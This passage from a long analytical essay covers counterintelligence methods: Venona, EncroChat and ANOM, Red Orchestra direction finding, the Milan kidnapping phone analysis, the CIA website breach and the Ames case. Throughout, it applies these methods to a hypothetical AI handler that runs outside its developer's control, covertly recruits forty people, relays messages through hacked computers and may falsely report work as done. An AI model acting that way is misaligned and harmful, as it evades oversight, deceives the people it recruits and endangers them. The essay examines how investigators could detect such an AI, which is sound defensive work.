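The telegrams usually referred to sources by cover names. From October 1948 the FBI agent Robert Lamphere worked with Gardner to identify the people behind them. They collected every mention of a cover name and noted any detail about the person's job, family, travels or documents. The FBI then compared these details with its files and made inquiries.

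Some cover names were easy to identify. One telegram contained the real name of Theodore Hall, a young physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, whom the KGB later called MLAD, or "youngster". The KGB called the film producer Boris Morros FROST, which in Russian is *moroz*, close to his surname. LIBERAL, earlier known as ANTENNA, had a wife called Ethel, which was a good clue but not enough by itself. The FBI identified him as Julius Rosenberg only in 1950, during the arrests that followed the confession of the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

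The source HOMER took longer to find. KGB telegrams quoted diplomatic documents he had supplied, and the Army searched the State Department's records for the originals but did not find them. In December 1948 its analysts proposed asking the British whether the documents were theirs. According to a telegram from June 1944, HOMER's wife was in New York with her mother, expecting a baby. The clues fitted Donald Maclean, who had been a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington. He fled to the Soviet Union in May 1951 before anyone could question him.

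Identifying a source depends heavily on the number of clues. Suppose a source could be any of 10,000 officials, and each clue fits one official in ten. If the clues are independent, one clue leaves 1,000 candidates, three leave ten, and four leave one. In the New York telegrams, most of the cover names that nobody ever identified appear three times or fewer. Benson records that by August 1958 analysts had found 653 cover names in KGB traffic between the United States and Moscow and identified 222, some of them Soviet officers.

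Later evidence filled some of the gaps. In the 1990s Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied extracts from the KGB's archives into notebooks. The Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks and Venona Index Concordance* (2014) matches names in the notebooks with names in the telegrams. The notebooks showed that PERS, a source on the atomic bomb whom the codebreakers had been unable to identify, was an engineer named Russell McNutt.

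### What a decrypted telegram could prove

The Army gave the FBI its translations on condition that the bureau never reveal them or use them in court. Hatch calls them "starter kits" for investigations that had to find other evidence. When the telegrams led the FBI to Judith Coplon at the Justice Department, agents let her see a false secret document and arrested her in March 1949 as she met a Soviet official. Agents had no such opportunity with Hall, who withstood questioning. The government had no direct evidence against him besides the telegrams, so he was never charged.

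Apart from the need for secrecy, the telegrams would have been hard to use as evidence. In a memorandum of February 1956, the FBI official Alan Belmont warned that a court might reject them as hearsay, since they recorded what one Soviet officer had told another. The translations also had gaps, and prosecutors would have had to prove whom each cover name referred to.

Historians disagree about how far the telegrams prove guilt. In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr count 349 people in the United States who had covert relationships with Soviet intelligence, although fewer than half are known by name. They argue that publishing the telegrams would have prevented decades of campaigning to prove Rosenberg innocent. The journalist Victor Navasky replied in *Cold War Ghosts* (2001) that many of the supposed spies had only exchanged information lawfully with people they trusted.

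Benson begins his history by warning that a name in the traffic is not certain proof of secret or illegal work. Roosevelt had a cover name, and some of the people mentioned may have been helping the FBI. A Soviet officer might also have described an acquaintance as a source to impress Moscow. A single mention of someone an officer hoped to recruit proves very little, but the case against Rosenberg is strong because many telegrams describe what he did and other evidence agrees with them.

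### Taking over the messaging service

Police now read criminal networks' messages on a far larger scale than Venona did, usually without breaking any code. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, and about 60,000 people used them. French police found the company's servers in France, and in April 2020 they began using them to install a hidden program on the phones. The program copied messages that the phones held in readable form, so the encryption made no difference. Police in several countries followed drug deals and plans for violence almost in real time until June, when EncroChat discovered the intrusion and told its customers to get rid of their phones. Three years later Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported 6,558 arrests worldwide and close to €900 million seized or frozen. Investigators had analysed more than 115 million conversations.

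EncroChat's customers used nicknames, so detectives had to work out who they were, as Gardner and Lamphere had, but with more evidence. Merseyside Police identified a Liverpool drug dealer, Carl Stewart, from a photograph he had sent of his hand holding a piece of Stilton, which showed enough of his fingers and palm for them to analyse his prints. The messages could also be used as evidence in court. British law generally bars evidence from communications intercepted in transit, but in 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that police had taken these messages from storage on the phones.

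The FBI went further with ANOM and ran the service itself. In 2018 a developer of encrypted phones for criminals, hoping for a lighter sentence, offered the bureau his new product. The FBI and the Australian police had him build in a hidden way to decrypt every message, and he sold the phones through distributors whom criminals already trusted. By June 2021 there were more than 12,000 ANOM phones in over 100 countries, and police had collected 27 million messages and announced more than 800 arrests. Closing other services helped bring in customers. After police moved against a rival, Sky ECC, in March 2021, active ANOM users rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000.

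Both operations depended on criminals gathering on a service that few other people used. Police therefore had a reason to target it and could expect much of what they collected to be relevant.

### Messages between an AI and its recruits

The test network is unlikely to have the weakness that Venona exploited. Ordinary messaging apps generate their own keys, so nobody has to print or distribute them, and the better apps change keys constantly. The apps' programmers still make mistakes, but police could not rely on finding one.

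The forty recruits still have to read their instructions on something, usually a phone. Police who seize and unlock it can read whatever the recruit has kept. Orlin Roussev's phone exposed his whole group, but the phone of a recruit who deals only with the AI would hold just one of the forty conversations.

The company that carries the messages may be more useful. Many email services and job platforms can read their customers' messages, and a court can order them to hand those messages over. If all forty recruits wrote to the same account, its mailbox would expose all of them. With end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient hold the keys, the company may be able to provide little more than a record of who contacted whom.

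An operation like ANOM would reach fewer of them. The twenty-five who believe they have an ordinary employer have no reason to buy a phone designed for criminals. They are more likely to use an app that millions of innocent people use, and a court should be much more reluctant to let police put a hidden program on all those people's phones.

Reading the messages would also raise a dispute like the one over Venona. An AI's notes might list all forty people as recruits, though most of them thought they were delivering parcels or doing research for a company. The notes might be wrong, since language models sometimes report work nobody has done. Investigators would need to check what each person actually did and knew before treating the list as evidence against anyone.

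### New weaknesses and stored messages

AI is also changing codebreaking. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, November 2026). One weakness lets an attacker get around older protections on digital signatures, which could help a forger but would not by itself decrypt a stored message. The other involves factoring many keys at once, which could expose messages protected by those keys.

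In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) did not announce a pause. The companies said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and that they had restricted access to the findings. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell which encrypted messages, if any, the findings would open.

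If a weakness does affect a common messaging system, anyone who has stored its encrypted traffic may be able to read it years later, as the Army did with the Soviet telegrams. But if an app creates temporary keys and then deletes them, factoring one long-lasting key would not decrypt all its old messages. A properly used one-time pad would remain secure, because it doesn't rely on any mathematical problem being hard. A hostile service, or an AI handler capable of finding such weaknesses, might also use them to read the investigators' own messages.

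Someone would also need to have saved the test network's messages. The Army knew which telegrams to save in 1939 because they passed between Moscow and Soviet missions abroad. An AI handler has no embassy, so an intelligence service would probably have the handler's messages only if it had stored encrypted traffic in bulk. It would still need a lead to know which messages to decrypt.

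## Finding communicators without reading their messages

Even a message that nobody can decrypt has to get from the sender to the recipient, which can expose both of them. Direction finding locates the source of a radio transmission. Traffic analysis studies who contacts whom, when, how often and for how long. Phone and internet companies now record most of this automatically as metadata, which is information about a communication other than its content. Searching those records is called metadata analysis. These methods work only if communicating leaves a trace of place, time or partner, and somebody collects it before it disappears.

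### How bearings locate a transmitter

A direction-finding station measures the direction from which a signal arrives. This bearing gives a line on the map, and the transmitter could be anywhere along it. A second station some distance away gives another line, and the transmitter should be near the point where the two cross. Lines from three stations usually form a small triangle instead of meeting exactly, and the size of the triangle gives a rough idea of the error.

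A bearing that is two degrees off misses the transmitter by about 21 kilometres when taken from 600 kilometres away, but by only 17 metres when taken from 500 metres away. Distant stations can therefore identify the city at best, so people with portable receivers have to search its streets.

A long transmission gives the stations time to find the signal, confirm they are all hearing the same one and take bearings. If the operator keeps to a schedule, they also know when to listen. Repeated transmissions let them average their bearings. If the errors are random, averaging sixteen bearings cuts the typical error to a quarter of that of a single bearing. Averaging doesn't help if a hill or a steel building bends the signal the same way every time.

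### The Red Orchestra

The Red Orchestra (*Rote Kapelle*) was the German name for Soviet intelligence networks in Western Europe during the Second World War. The CIA's *The Rote Kapelle* (1979) explains that the Abwehr, German military intelligence, already used *Kapelle*, or "band", for secret transmitters. By 1941 Victor Sukolov, a Soviet officer posing as a Uruguayan businessman, headed the Brussels network. His trading company did business with the German occupiers.

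The networks could send reports through Soviet embassies and trade missions until these closed in June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. After that, reports from Brussels, from Leopold Trepper's network in Paris and from a group in Berlin went through one radio station in Brussels, whose operator, Mikhail Makarov, had more messages than he could handle. *The Case of the "Rote Kapelle"*, a British study, notes that the networks had been well isolated from one another before the war, but that wartime communication difficulties wore this isolation down.

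German monitors first picked up the Brussels signal on 26 June, four days after the invasion, according to ASA Review's *The War in the Ether* (1952), a translation of German material. They couldn't read the messages. An encyclopaedia article, *Sonderkommando Rote Kapelle*, records that they had intercepted more than 250 by September, but they weren't sure until November, about five months after the first intercept, that the transmitter was in Brussels. Close-range teams arrived on 30 November and found three signals. Henry Piepe, the Abwehr officer in charge, chose the strongest, and the teams traced it to 101 rue des Atrébates less than two weeks after they arrived.

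In the early hours of 13 December the Germans raided the house and caught Makarov's assistant, Anton Danilov, while he was transmitting. They also arrested the cipher clerk, Sofie Posnanska, and the housekeeper, Rita Arnould. They arrested Makarov when he came to the house the next day. Trepper also came to the house, but his papers as a businessman from France were so convincing that the Germans let him go. He warned Sukolov, who fled to France.

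Direction finding had exposed one house and a handful of people. To get further, the Germans had to read the messages. According to ASA Review, they found about 500 enciphered messages and a half-destroyed worksheet, which showed that the clerk had taken her key from a book. Arnould gradually remembered the titles of eight or nine books that had been in the house. The library had since vanished, so the Germans bought copies. After about six weeks' work on the worksheet, codebreakers recovered a short piece of the key containing the name "Proctor", which they then found in one of the novels.

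The CIA history credits Johannes Wenzel, a later Brussels operator. The Germans located him by direction finding, arrested him on 30 July 1942 and got him to explain the ciphers. Both accounts may be partly true. The account involving the novel is scornful of the Abwehr's Brussels office and seems to come from the rival radio service, which had reason to praise its own codebreakers.

Moscow's own radio messages exposed its sources in Berlin. Their radio link to Moscow had failed because the call signs changed with every transmission and the two ends had got out of step. Moscow therefore radioed the names and addresses of three Berlin contacts to Brussels and asked Sukolov's group to have them restore the link. A message the Germans intercepted on 28 August 1941 named Ilse Stoebe and gave her address in Charlottenburg. Another address led to Harro Schulze-Boysen, a lieutenant in the Air Ministry.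 The Gestapo, the German secret police, watched him and noticed that he met a senior official, Arvid Harnack, at regular times. It arrested Schulze-Boysen on 30 August 1942 and Stoebe on 12 September. Meanwhile, other Germans were using captured radios to deceive Moscow.

In Switzerland, direction finding achieved much less. From June 1941 the Germans tracked three transmitters near Lake Geneva that were in contact with Moscow. Because Switzerland was neutral, the Germans couldn't just raid the buildings, and they couldn't read the messages until the summer of 1944. Locating a transmitter is of little use to investigators who can't get to it or persuade the local police to act.

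### The phones in Milan

Traffic analysis began with radio as well. Shortly before the invasion, German monitors noticed an enormous rise in the number of messages on one Soviet network, though they could not read them. Mobile phones make traffic analysis easier because the phone company records both numbers, the time, the call's length and the mast that carried it.

The best-documented case involves a CIA kidnapping team rather than a network of sources, but the method is the same. On 17 February 2003, men forced Osama Mustafa Hassan Nasr, an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar, into a van in Milan. He had asylum in Italy, where police were investigating him for links to terrorism. A 2005 arrest order from Milan's court, the Tribunale di Milano, describes how the police traced the team.

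A witness had seen a man on the street talking on a mobile phone, so the police obtained records from nearby masts. The first warrant gave the wrong date, 17 March, and the police had to request the records again. Their report on the useless data is dated October 2003, almost eight months after the kidnapping, so the case depended on the phone companies still having the records for the correct date. Meanwhile, American officials had told Italy that Nasr was thought to be in the Balkans. The inquiry made little progress until April 2004, when Nasr rang his wife from Egypt on a line the police were tapping.

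The mast nearest the kidnapping carried about 2,000 calls in the two and a half hours around it, according to the newspaper report *Italy officer tells of spying on spies* (2008). Bruno Megale, the head of Milan's anti-terrorism police, used software to find phones that had called one another. He told the court that eleven stood out at first and then seventeen, NBC News reported in *Cop: Phones link Americans to cleric's kidnap*. The police widened the group by following those phones' other calls. Accounts of the final number range from 33 to 60.

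The users of these phones made 62 calls that day, nearly all very short and most frequent around the time Nasr disappeared. Virtually all the phones stopped working in Italy soon afterwards, most within three days. Many were registered to people or companies unconnected to the users, including six to one Romanian. Some of the phones travelled by motorway to the American air base at Aviano, and a user rang the base's head of security three times on the way. Toll records showed two vans and a car making much of the same journey. Abandoning the phones was more suspicious than making the short calls, because builders on a large site might also make dozens of short calls to one another but wouldn't normally all abandon their phones that week.

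The police still had to identify the people using the phones. Hotel stays helped, and so did the team's credit cards, two of which shared the first fourteen of their sixteen digits. An Italian newspaper article, translated on Watching America, reported that one handset came back into use a year and a half later with a new SIM card. The police recognised the handset's serial number, which led them to an employee of the American diplomatic service in Rome.

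A judge later convicted 23 Americans in their absence, including Robert Lady, the CIA's former Milan chief. Lady's phone had been in contact with a team member's phone four times on the day of the kidnapping and was in Egypt two weeks later.

### Searching a whole country for odd phones

Unlike the police in Milan, spy-hunters in Lebanon had no crime with a known time and place to start from, so they had to look for unusual phones across much of the country. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party backed by Iran, searched for phones that people used rarely, or only briefly and always from the same places, according to CBS News' *Hezbollah beats CIA at spy game in Lebanon*. Its investigators then asked who in the area had information worth selling. By one estimate, Hezbollah and the Lebanese government caught 100 Israeli sources this way.

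The CIA studied those arrests, concluded that its own sources were vulnerable to the same analysis and told managers to take extra care. It lost several sources in 2011 anyway. *CIA forced to curb spying in Lebanon* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) cites an unnamed person who said that some of these sources had used their phones only to call their handlers. Software could find such phones in the billing and mast records of hundreds of thousands of numbers. The same person put the losses at up to a dozen people, a figure American officials disputed.

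People who aren't spies may also use a phone oddly, for example because they keep it for emergencies or an affair. Suppose a country has three million phones, twenty of which belong to spies. A search flags all twenty, but also one in 10,000 of the ordinary phones, or about 300. Only one in sixteen of the flagged phones belongs to a spy. Investigators next check which of the users have access to secrets. If all the spies have access but only one in fifty of the others does, twenty spies and six innocent people remain. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Hezbollah still needed detectives after its software had flagged suspicious phones.

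Phone records may not explain all the CIA's losses. Good Morning America's *CIA spies caught fear execution Middle East* reported that two Hezbollah double agents had pretended to work for the agency and learnt where its officers met their sources. Combating Terrorism Center's *Hizb Allah's Counterintelligence War* cautions that public sources can't show how far the infiltration went, and that Hezbollah gained prestige by publicising the spies it caught. Hezbollah was selective about phone evidence. After Lebanon arrested a phone company technician as an alleged Israeli spy, Hezbollah argued that the company's records were worthless to the tribunal investigating the murder of former prime minister Rafiq Hariri.

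Iran began reviewing its citizens' foreign travel after a general in its Revolutionary Guards disappeared in Turkey in 2007. It used travel and expense records to find people who were selling nuclear secrets, according to The Washington Times (2011). The CIA also lost sources in Iran and China through websites that many of them shared.

### Searching stored images and movements

Hezbollah's search took years. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organisation RAND, argues that AI could make such searches much faster and extend them to cameras and microphones. He points out that following a trained intelligence officer used to take several teams and a lot of waiting. Cities now store huge amounts of video and location data, nearly all of it innocent, and AI can search it without anyone having to watch. If an officer under surveillance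 brushes past a stranger, software could flag a possible handover, identify the stranger by face and start following that person too.

Mulligan sees limits to this. Many people drop paper cups in the street every day, and very occasionally one of them is an intelligence officer leaving a hidden message for a source. It isn't obvious that any surveillance system could tell the two apart. A security service can't inspect every cup, but it can inspect those dropped by people it already suspects. Mulligan suggests that an AI system might pay passers-by to check a piece of litter or take a photograph. He writes mainly about what services should prepare for, and little about what they do now.

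### Following an AI that never meets anyone

Mulligan's cameras work best when a service already knows whom to watch, such as an officer at an embassy. An AI handler can't be followed and doesn't meet anyone in person, so physical surveillance could catch only its recruits, and only if someone already had a reason to watch them or their task looked suspicious. The twenty-five people in the test network who think they have an ordinary employer may do nothing more unusual in public than deliver a parcel.

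The AI depends on electronic communication even more than the Brussels network did. Mulligan expects intelligence officers to rely more on hidden packages and brief meetings if AI makes electronic messages less secure. An AI can't leave a package itself, so it would have to send a recruit and give that recruit instructions through a phone or computer. All its contact with the forty therefore runs through companies that carry messages, host accounts or provide internet connections. These companies usually keep some metadata even when they can't read the messages.

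Those records would probably be a poor source of first leads. The Milan software looked for phones that called one another, but the forty recruits don't know one another. Hezbollah looked for phones with almost no ordinary use, but most of these recruits would be using the same phones they use to call their families. An account in touch with forty people looks much like that of a small delivery firm or a recruitment agency. The AI might answer at all hours and carry on many conversations at once, which would suggest that no single person was typing, but customer service chatbots do the same.

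After one arrest, the same records become much more useful, because the contact list of an account the AI uses to reach everyone would be enough to find the other thirty-nine. If the AI uses several accounts, investigators have to look for something that connects them, such as a payment card or the internet address used to log in.

Investigators can use an internet address to trace an AI's messages, much as Piepe used bearings to trace radio signals. If the AI runs outside its developer's control, the address may lead to a cloud company and from there to the machine the police need to copy. It may also lead only to a hacked home computer that the AI was using to relay its messages, and the police would then need that computer's connection records to trace the next machine. If that machine is in a country that won't help, the police may know where it is but be unable to seize it, as the Germans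 were with the transmitters near Geneva.

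## When many sources share one communication system

When many sources share one communication system, investigators who recognise how one source communicates can find others without reading their messages. They search for a feature that the sources' methods have in common, such as a line of computer code or a run of internet addresses. This works only if the feature is rare among innocent people, investigators can search for it widely, and they can then identify who is using what they find.

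The CIA lost sources in Iran this way between about 2009 and 2013. It lost more in China over the same years, but former officials disagree about how much a shared system was to blame there.

### A football website in Iran

In 2007 an Iranian engineer, Gholamreza Hosseini, wrote to the CIA through its public website to say he had worked at the nuclear site at Natanz. Schectman and Sharafedin (2022), who investigated his case for Reuters, report that a year later the agency gave him the address of Iraniangoals.com, which looked like a basic Persian football news site. When he typed a password into the search bar, a hidden window opened for messages to and from his handlers. Iranian officers arrested him at Tehran airport in late 2010, and he had the impression that his interrogators already knew everything.

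Former CIA officials told Reuters that the agency gave each such website to only one source, so that one capture would not endanger the rest. But the agency had mass-produced the sites. Two independent analysts who examined Hosseini's site for Reuters found that its code, which any visitor could display, contained the words "message" and "compose" and labelled the search bar "password". The CIA had often bought hosting space by the dozen, so many of the sites had consecutive internet addresses.

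One of the analysts was Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. He started from Hosseini's site alone and used only public material, such as archived web pages and old scans of the internet. Schectman and Sharafedin report that he found more than 350 sites with the same messaging system. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022) puts the whole network at 885 sites, in at least 29 languages and aimed at 36 or more countries. Citizen Lab withheld its full method to protect people connected with the sites, but it thought that a motivated amateur could have mapped the network while it was online. According to heise online's *CIA disguised espionage communications as Star Wars fan site*, Ciro Santilli, a Brazilian amateur, has since identified over 350 of the sites from archives, though he could start from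 names that Reuters had published.

Iran still had to identify the people using the websites. Schectman and Sharafedin explain that it only had to wait and see who visited. These crude pages probably had very few innocent visitors, while a popular football site would have had thousands.

Yahoo News reported in 2018 that Iran had used Google to find the websites (Axios, *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google*, 2018). The CIA did not fully understand what had happened until 2013, after many of its sources had gone missing. The Reuters analysts judged that the system may have exposed at least 20 Iranian sources besides Hosseini, and possibly hundreds in other countries.

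The shared communication system does not explain all the arrests in Iran. Reuters interviewed six former informants, and only Hosseini said that he had used the system. Another, Mohammad Aghaei, met a CIA officer at the American consulate in Istanbul, although the CIA already knew that Iranian operatives were watching it. His interrogators told him they knew about the meetings.

### The contractor's warning

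John Reidy worked at the CIA as a contractor from 2005 until January 2009. His *Appeal to the External Review Panel* (Reidy, 2014) describes conflicting intelligence reports and sources who suddenly broke off contact. He concluded that the agency's sources were in danger, and wrote several cables that made at least 25 recommendations. By his account, the office in charge adopted none of them, and he then lost his contract. In 2010 former colleagues told him that the disaster he had predicted had happened and had compromised more than 70 per cent of "our operations". By then he was working for another contractor, which fired him in November 2011, days after he told managers that the House intelligence committee wanted to speak to him. The company said he had a conflict of interest because he owned a business.

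The CIA blacked out much of the appeal before releasing it, and the remaining text does not describe the websites. The National Security Archive (2018), which republished the appeal, links it to them based on the Yahoo News report. That report applied a figure of close to 70 per cent to operations worldwide, but Reidy got the figure second-hand, and "our operations" may mean only those of his old office. He was also in a dispute with the agency. His dates matter more than the percentage, because a warning written before 2009 came at least a year before the losses in China began.

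### Two explanations for the losses in China

From the last weeks of 2010 until the end of 2012, China dismantled the CIA's network there. The New York Times, in a version carried by the Taipei Times (2017), reported that China had killed at least a dozen sources and killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 in all. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) put the number executed at about 30, including people close to the sources. The people Foreign Policy interviewed said China eventually killed every source it detained, whereas those the Times interviewed said some went to prison. All these figures come from unnamed officials.

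Foreign Policy's informants also described the CIA's communication system in China, an encrypted program that sources used on ordinary computers. New sources received an interim version, in case they turned out to be double agents, and vetted sources used the main one. The CIA meant to keep the two separate, but a technical error connected them. When the FBI and the NSA tested the interim version, they found that an expert with access to it could also get into the main one. Some digital links led back to the CIA's website. The agency had first used the system in Middle Eastern war zones, then moved it to China, where the government watches internet traffic for unusual patterns.

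This account does not quite match the Iranian one, in which each source had a website, and Axios calls the two systems similar but not identical. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* says Iran found the flaw first and probably shared it with China, while Axios found it unclear whether the two countries had worked together.

The other explanation is a traitor. Jerry Chun Shing Lee left the CIA in 2007 after 13 years and moved to Hong Kong. In April 2010, two Chinese intelligence officers offered him $100,000 and promised to look after him for life, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*. They then sent him written requests for information, and large cash deposits began reaching his bank account within weeks. In August 2012, the FBI searched his hotel room in Honolulu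 and found notebooks with the true names of CIA sources. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2019 and received a 19-year prison sentence.

AP's *Ex-CIA officer gets 19 years in China spy conspiracy* reported that prosecutors admitted they had no direct evidence of what Lee had passed on. They inferred it from more than $840,000 that he could not explain. The judge thought "something of value" had probably changed hands but said he could not be certain. Some of the Chinese requests were for information about how the CIA communicated with its sources, so Lee might have helped to expose the system as well as individuals.

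Lee can hardly account for the losses by himself. His notes named eight sources, and most of the notes concerned his work before 2004. Even if he betrayed all eight and China caught every one, at least ten of the 18 to 20 lost sources would still need another explanation. His lawyers said there was no evidence that any of the eight had been harmed. Foreign Policy's informants said the CIA restricted knowledge of its sources so tightly that Lee would not have known who most of them were.

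A breach of the shared system better explains both the number of losses and how accurately China identified sources. One official recalled that the Chinese "were always pulling in the right people". But some of the sources China identified were not active users of the system. A joint CIA and FBI task force considered an informant, careless spying and the breached system as possible causes, and blamed a combination, according to one former official.

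It would fit the dates if Lee named a source in 2010 and the Chinese seized that person's computer, then used the program on it to find the others. Foreign Policy mentions this possibility, but the Chinese could just as well have got the program from a double agent to whom the CIA had given it, or they might have searched for odd internet traffic. Montague (2019), in *Ex-C.I.A. Officer Sentenced to 19 Years in Chinese Espionage Conspiracy*, reports that investigators never established whether Lee had any part in the losses. The evidence for the breach is better but still incomplete. Citizen Lab showed independently that the websites were easy to find, but the account of what happened inside the Chinese system comes from a few anonymous officials.

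The damage may have spread to a third country. One of those officials said there were strong indications that China had passed its findings to Russia, where some sources used a similar system. At about that time several sources in Russia suddenly broke off contact with the CIA.

### One system or ten

Suppose a service has one hundred sources who all use the same communication system. If the other side learns to recognise that system, all one hundred are exposed. If the sources are split evenly among ten unrelated systems, recognising one system exposes only ten of them.

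The average loss depends on how the other side discovers a system. Suppose that each source has a 1 per cent chance per year of being caught for reasons unrelated to the system, and that any capture exposes everyone who uses the same system. If a hundred sources share one system, the chance that at least one is caught in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so the service loses an average of 63 sources a year. With ten systems of ten sources each, each system has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ chance of exposure, or about 9.6 per cent, and the average loss falls to between nine and ten sources a year.

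Suppose instead that the other side finds systems by scanning the internet, and that each system has a 10 per cent chance of discovery however many people use it. The average loss is ten sources a year in both cases. The only advantage of having ten systems is that the service is very unlikely to lose everybody at once.

Both calculations assume that the ten systems share no feature an investigator could search for. The CIA had hundreds of websites, each for one source, but they were in effect a single system because they shared code and had neighbouring IP addresses.

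### Whether an AI's habits would connect its recruits

The forty recruits in the test network might use different apps and know their employer by different names, but the same AI would write to all of them. If its messages have a recognisable style, that style could be the shared feature.

Researchers can often tell which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to identify which of five chatbots had produced an answer. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The differences lay largely in word choice and persisted when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text. An AI that used a different persona for each recruit might therefore still be recognisable. But the program only had to choose among five known chatbots, while investigators would also have to consider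 other models and human writers.

Short messages are harder to attribute to a model. A detector that OpenAI released in 2023 was built for a different task, telling AI writing from human writing. It identified 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. OpenAI warned that it was very unreliable below 1,000 characters and withdrew it within six months. Newer tools may do much better, but a message telling someone to collect a parcel after four o'clock gives any tool little to measure. A long conversation provides more text. If the suspected model were twice as likely as any other author to write each message, ten independent messages would raise the odds about a thousandfold. The real gain would be smaller because messages in one conversation resemble one another.

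Even perfect attribution would identify only the model, which may have millions of other users. Suppose a messaging company can read a million conversations, and the same model helped write 100,000 innocent ones and 40 from the test network. A flawless search for the model's style would return all 100,040, of which about one in 2,500 belongs to the network. Investigators would need something more specific to search for, such as a false company name or an odd instruction that they had already seen on one recruit's phone. The company could not search the text at all if the conversations were end-to-end encrypted.

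Investigators who can't read the messages could still use timing to link the accounts. If the AI runs on one machine and that machine fails, all forty conversations stop together. Suppose it fails twenty times in three months, and an unrelated account has an even chance of being silent each time. Only about one unrelated account in a million would be silent during all twenty failures. But the accounts of any other business whose software ran on the same machine would also go silent each time, so the pattern would give investigators a lead rather than proof.

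The AI's accounts are probably the closest parallel to the CIA's websites. If the AI opened forty by the same procedure, they might share a hosting company, a registration pattern or a recovery address, much as the websites had neighbouring internet addresses. AI companies already use such similarities, along with behaviour, to attribute groups of accounts to one operator. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published threat reports do not give error rates for these attributions, so it is hard to say how often an innocent firm that opens accounts in bulk would look the same.

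## Money that a source cannot explain

The case against Jerry Lee, the former CIA officer in Hong Kong, rested largely on money he could not explain. Investigators call wealth that exceeds a person's known lawful income "unexplained affluence." It exposes a source only if the payments are large or regular enough to stand out against that income and somebody checks the source's explanation for them.

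### A house bought for cash

In 1985 Aldrich Ames headed the branch of the CIA's Soviet division that looked for security problems in the division's operations, which gave him access to the agency's sources inside Soviet intelligence. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), his divorce required him to pay about $46,000 in debts and support. On 16 April he went to the Soviet embassy in Washington and left a note asking the KGB for $50,000. The visit looked like part of his job because the CIA had authorised him to meet a diplomat there, Sergey Chuvakhin, as a possible recruit.

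Chuvakhin handed over the $50,000 on 17 May. On 13 June Ames gave him documents identifying more than ten CIA and FBI sources. After that the KGB usually paid Ames $20,000 to $50,000 in cash at a time, often at lunch with Chuvakhin.

From April 1985 to November 1993, Ames took home $336,164 in salary, about $3,300 a month, while he and his wife, Rosario, spent at least $1,397,300, or about $13,600 a month. In August 1989, just back from three years at the CIA's Rome office, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington, Virginia, more than his take-home pay for the whole period. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that his salary before tax was still only $69,843 when he was arrested.

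Ames let colleagues believe that Rosario came from a rich Colombian family. In Rome, a security officer raised the subject of Ames's spending with the senior CIA officer, but the story of the family money seems to have settled the matter. When he bought the house, the couple told their title insurance agent that they had inherited the money. He told a friend that Rosario's uncle had bought the house for them to celebrate the birth of their son, and he had a notarised letter prepared that made it look like a gift from his mother-in-law. These accounts contradicted one another, but Ames later said that nobody at the CIA had asked him where the money came from.

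His explanation was believable partly because a similar one had recently proved true. In 1988 a CIA employee reported that another officer in the Soviet division was living far beyond a government salary. The only investigator working on the lost Soviet sources spent a year on that case and learnt that the money came from a spouse's inheritance.

### An inquiry with one investigator

In November 1989 a colleague who knew Ames and his wife, Rosario, well told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that Ames had had little money before Rome and now seemed rich. The colleague also knew that Rosario's family was not wealthy. The lone investigator on the case found no record of a mortgage on the couple's house. In January 1990 the Treasury Department sent him details of three large transactions: cash deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, and an exchange of Italian lira for $22,107 in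 1989.

The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. When he returned, his superiors sent him abroad to pursue other leads. In December 1990 he asked the CIA's Office of Security to look into Ames again. The office found that Ames had borrowed $25,000 towards a Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious. It did not ask his other banks for records, and its officials later said they had not known that the law allowed them to.

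The CIA did not check the story about Rosario's family until July 1991, twenty months after the colleague's warning. An officer in Bogotá, relying on very little information, reported that the family was prominent, financially stable and had once donated land worth several million dollars. Ames had also passed a polygraph test that April. Investigators put the inquiry on hold in the autumn.

The CIA Inspector General concluded that assigning too few people to the financial inquiry had delayed the identification of Ames by at least two years. In its *Report of Investigation* (1994), the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence thought that investigators had leads that should have exposed him perhaps several years before 1994. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), the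 most useful bank records already existed in 1987 and 1988, but no investigator asked for them until the summer of 1992.

### Lunches and deposits

In 1991 the CIA and the FBI formed a joint team to find out who had betrayed their sources. The team listed 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases and chose 29 of them, including Ames, for closer attention. Sandy Grimes, a CIA officer on the team, compiled a daily log of Ames's activities. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, she said it covered everything from his credit card purchases to his cigarette breaks. It also listed the meetings with Chuvakhin that Ames had reported to the CIA to make them look legitimate.

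In June 1992 the CIA asked Ames's banks and credit card companies for his records. One evening that August, Grimes's colleague Dan Payne read out deposits from a newly arrived set of bank statements while she typed them into the log. The Washington Times (2013), reviewing a book that Grimes co-wrote, lists three matches from 1985:

| Lunch with Chuvakhin | Deposit | Days between |
|---|---|---|
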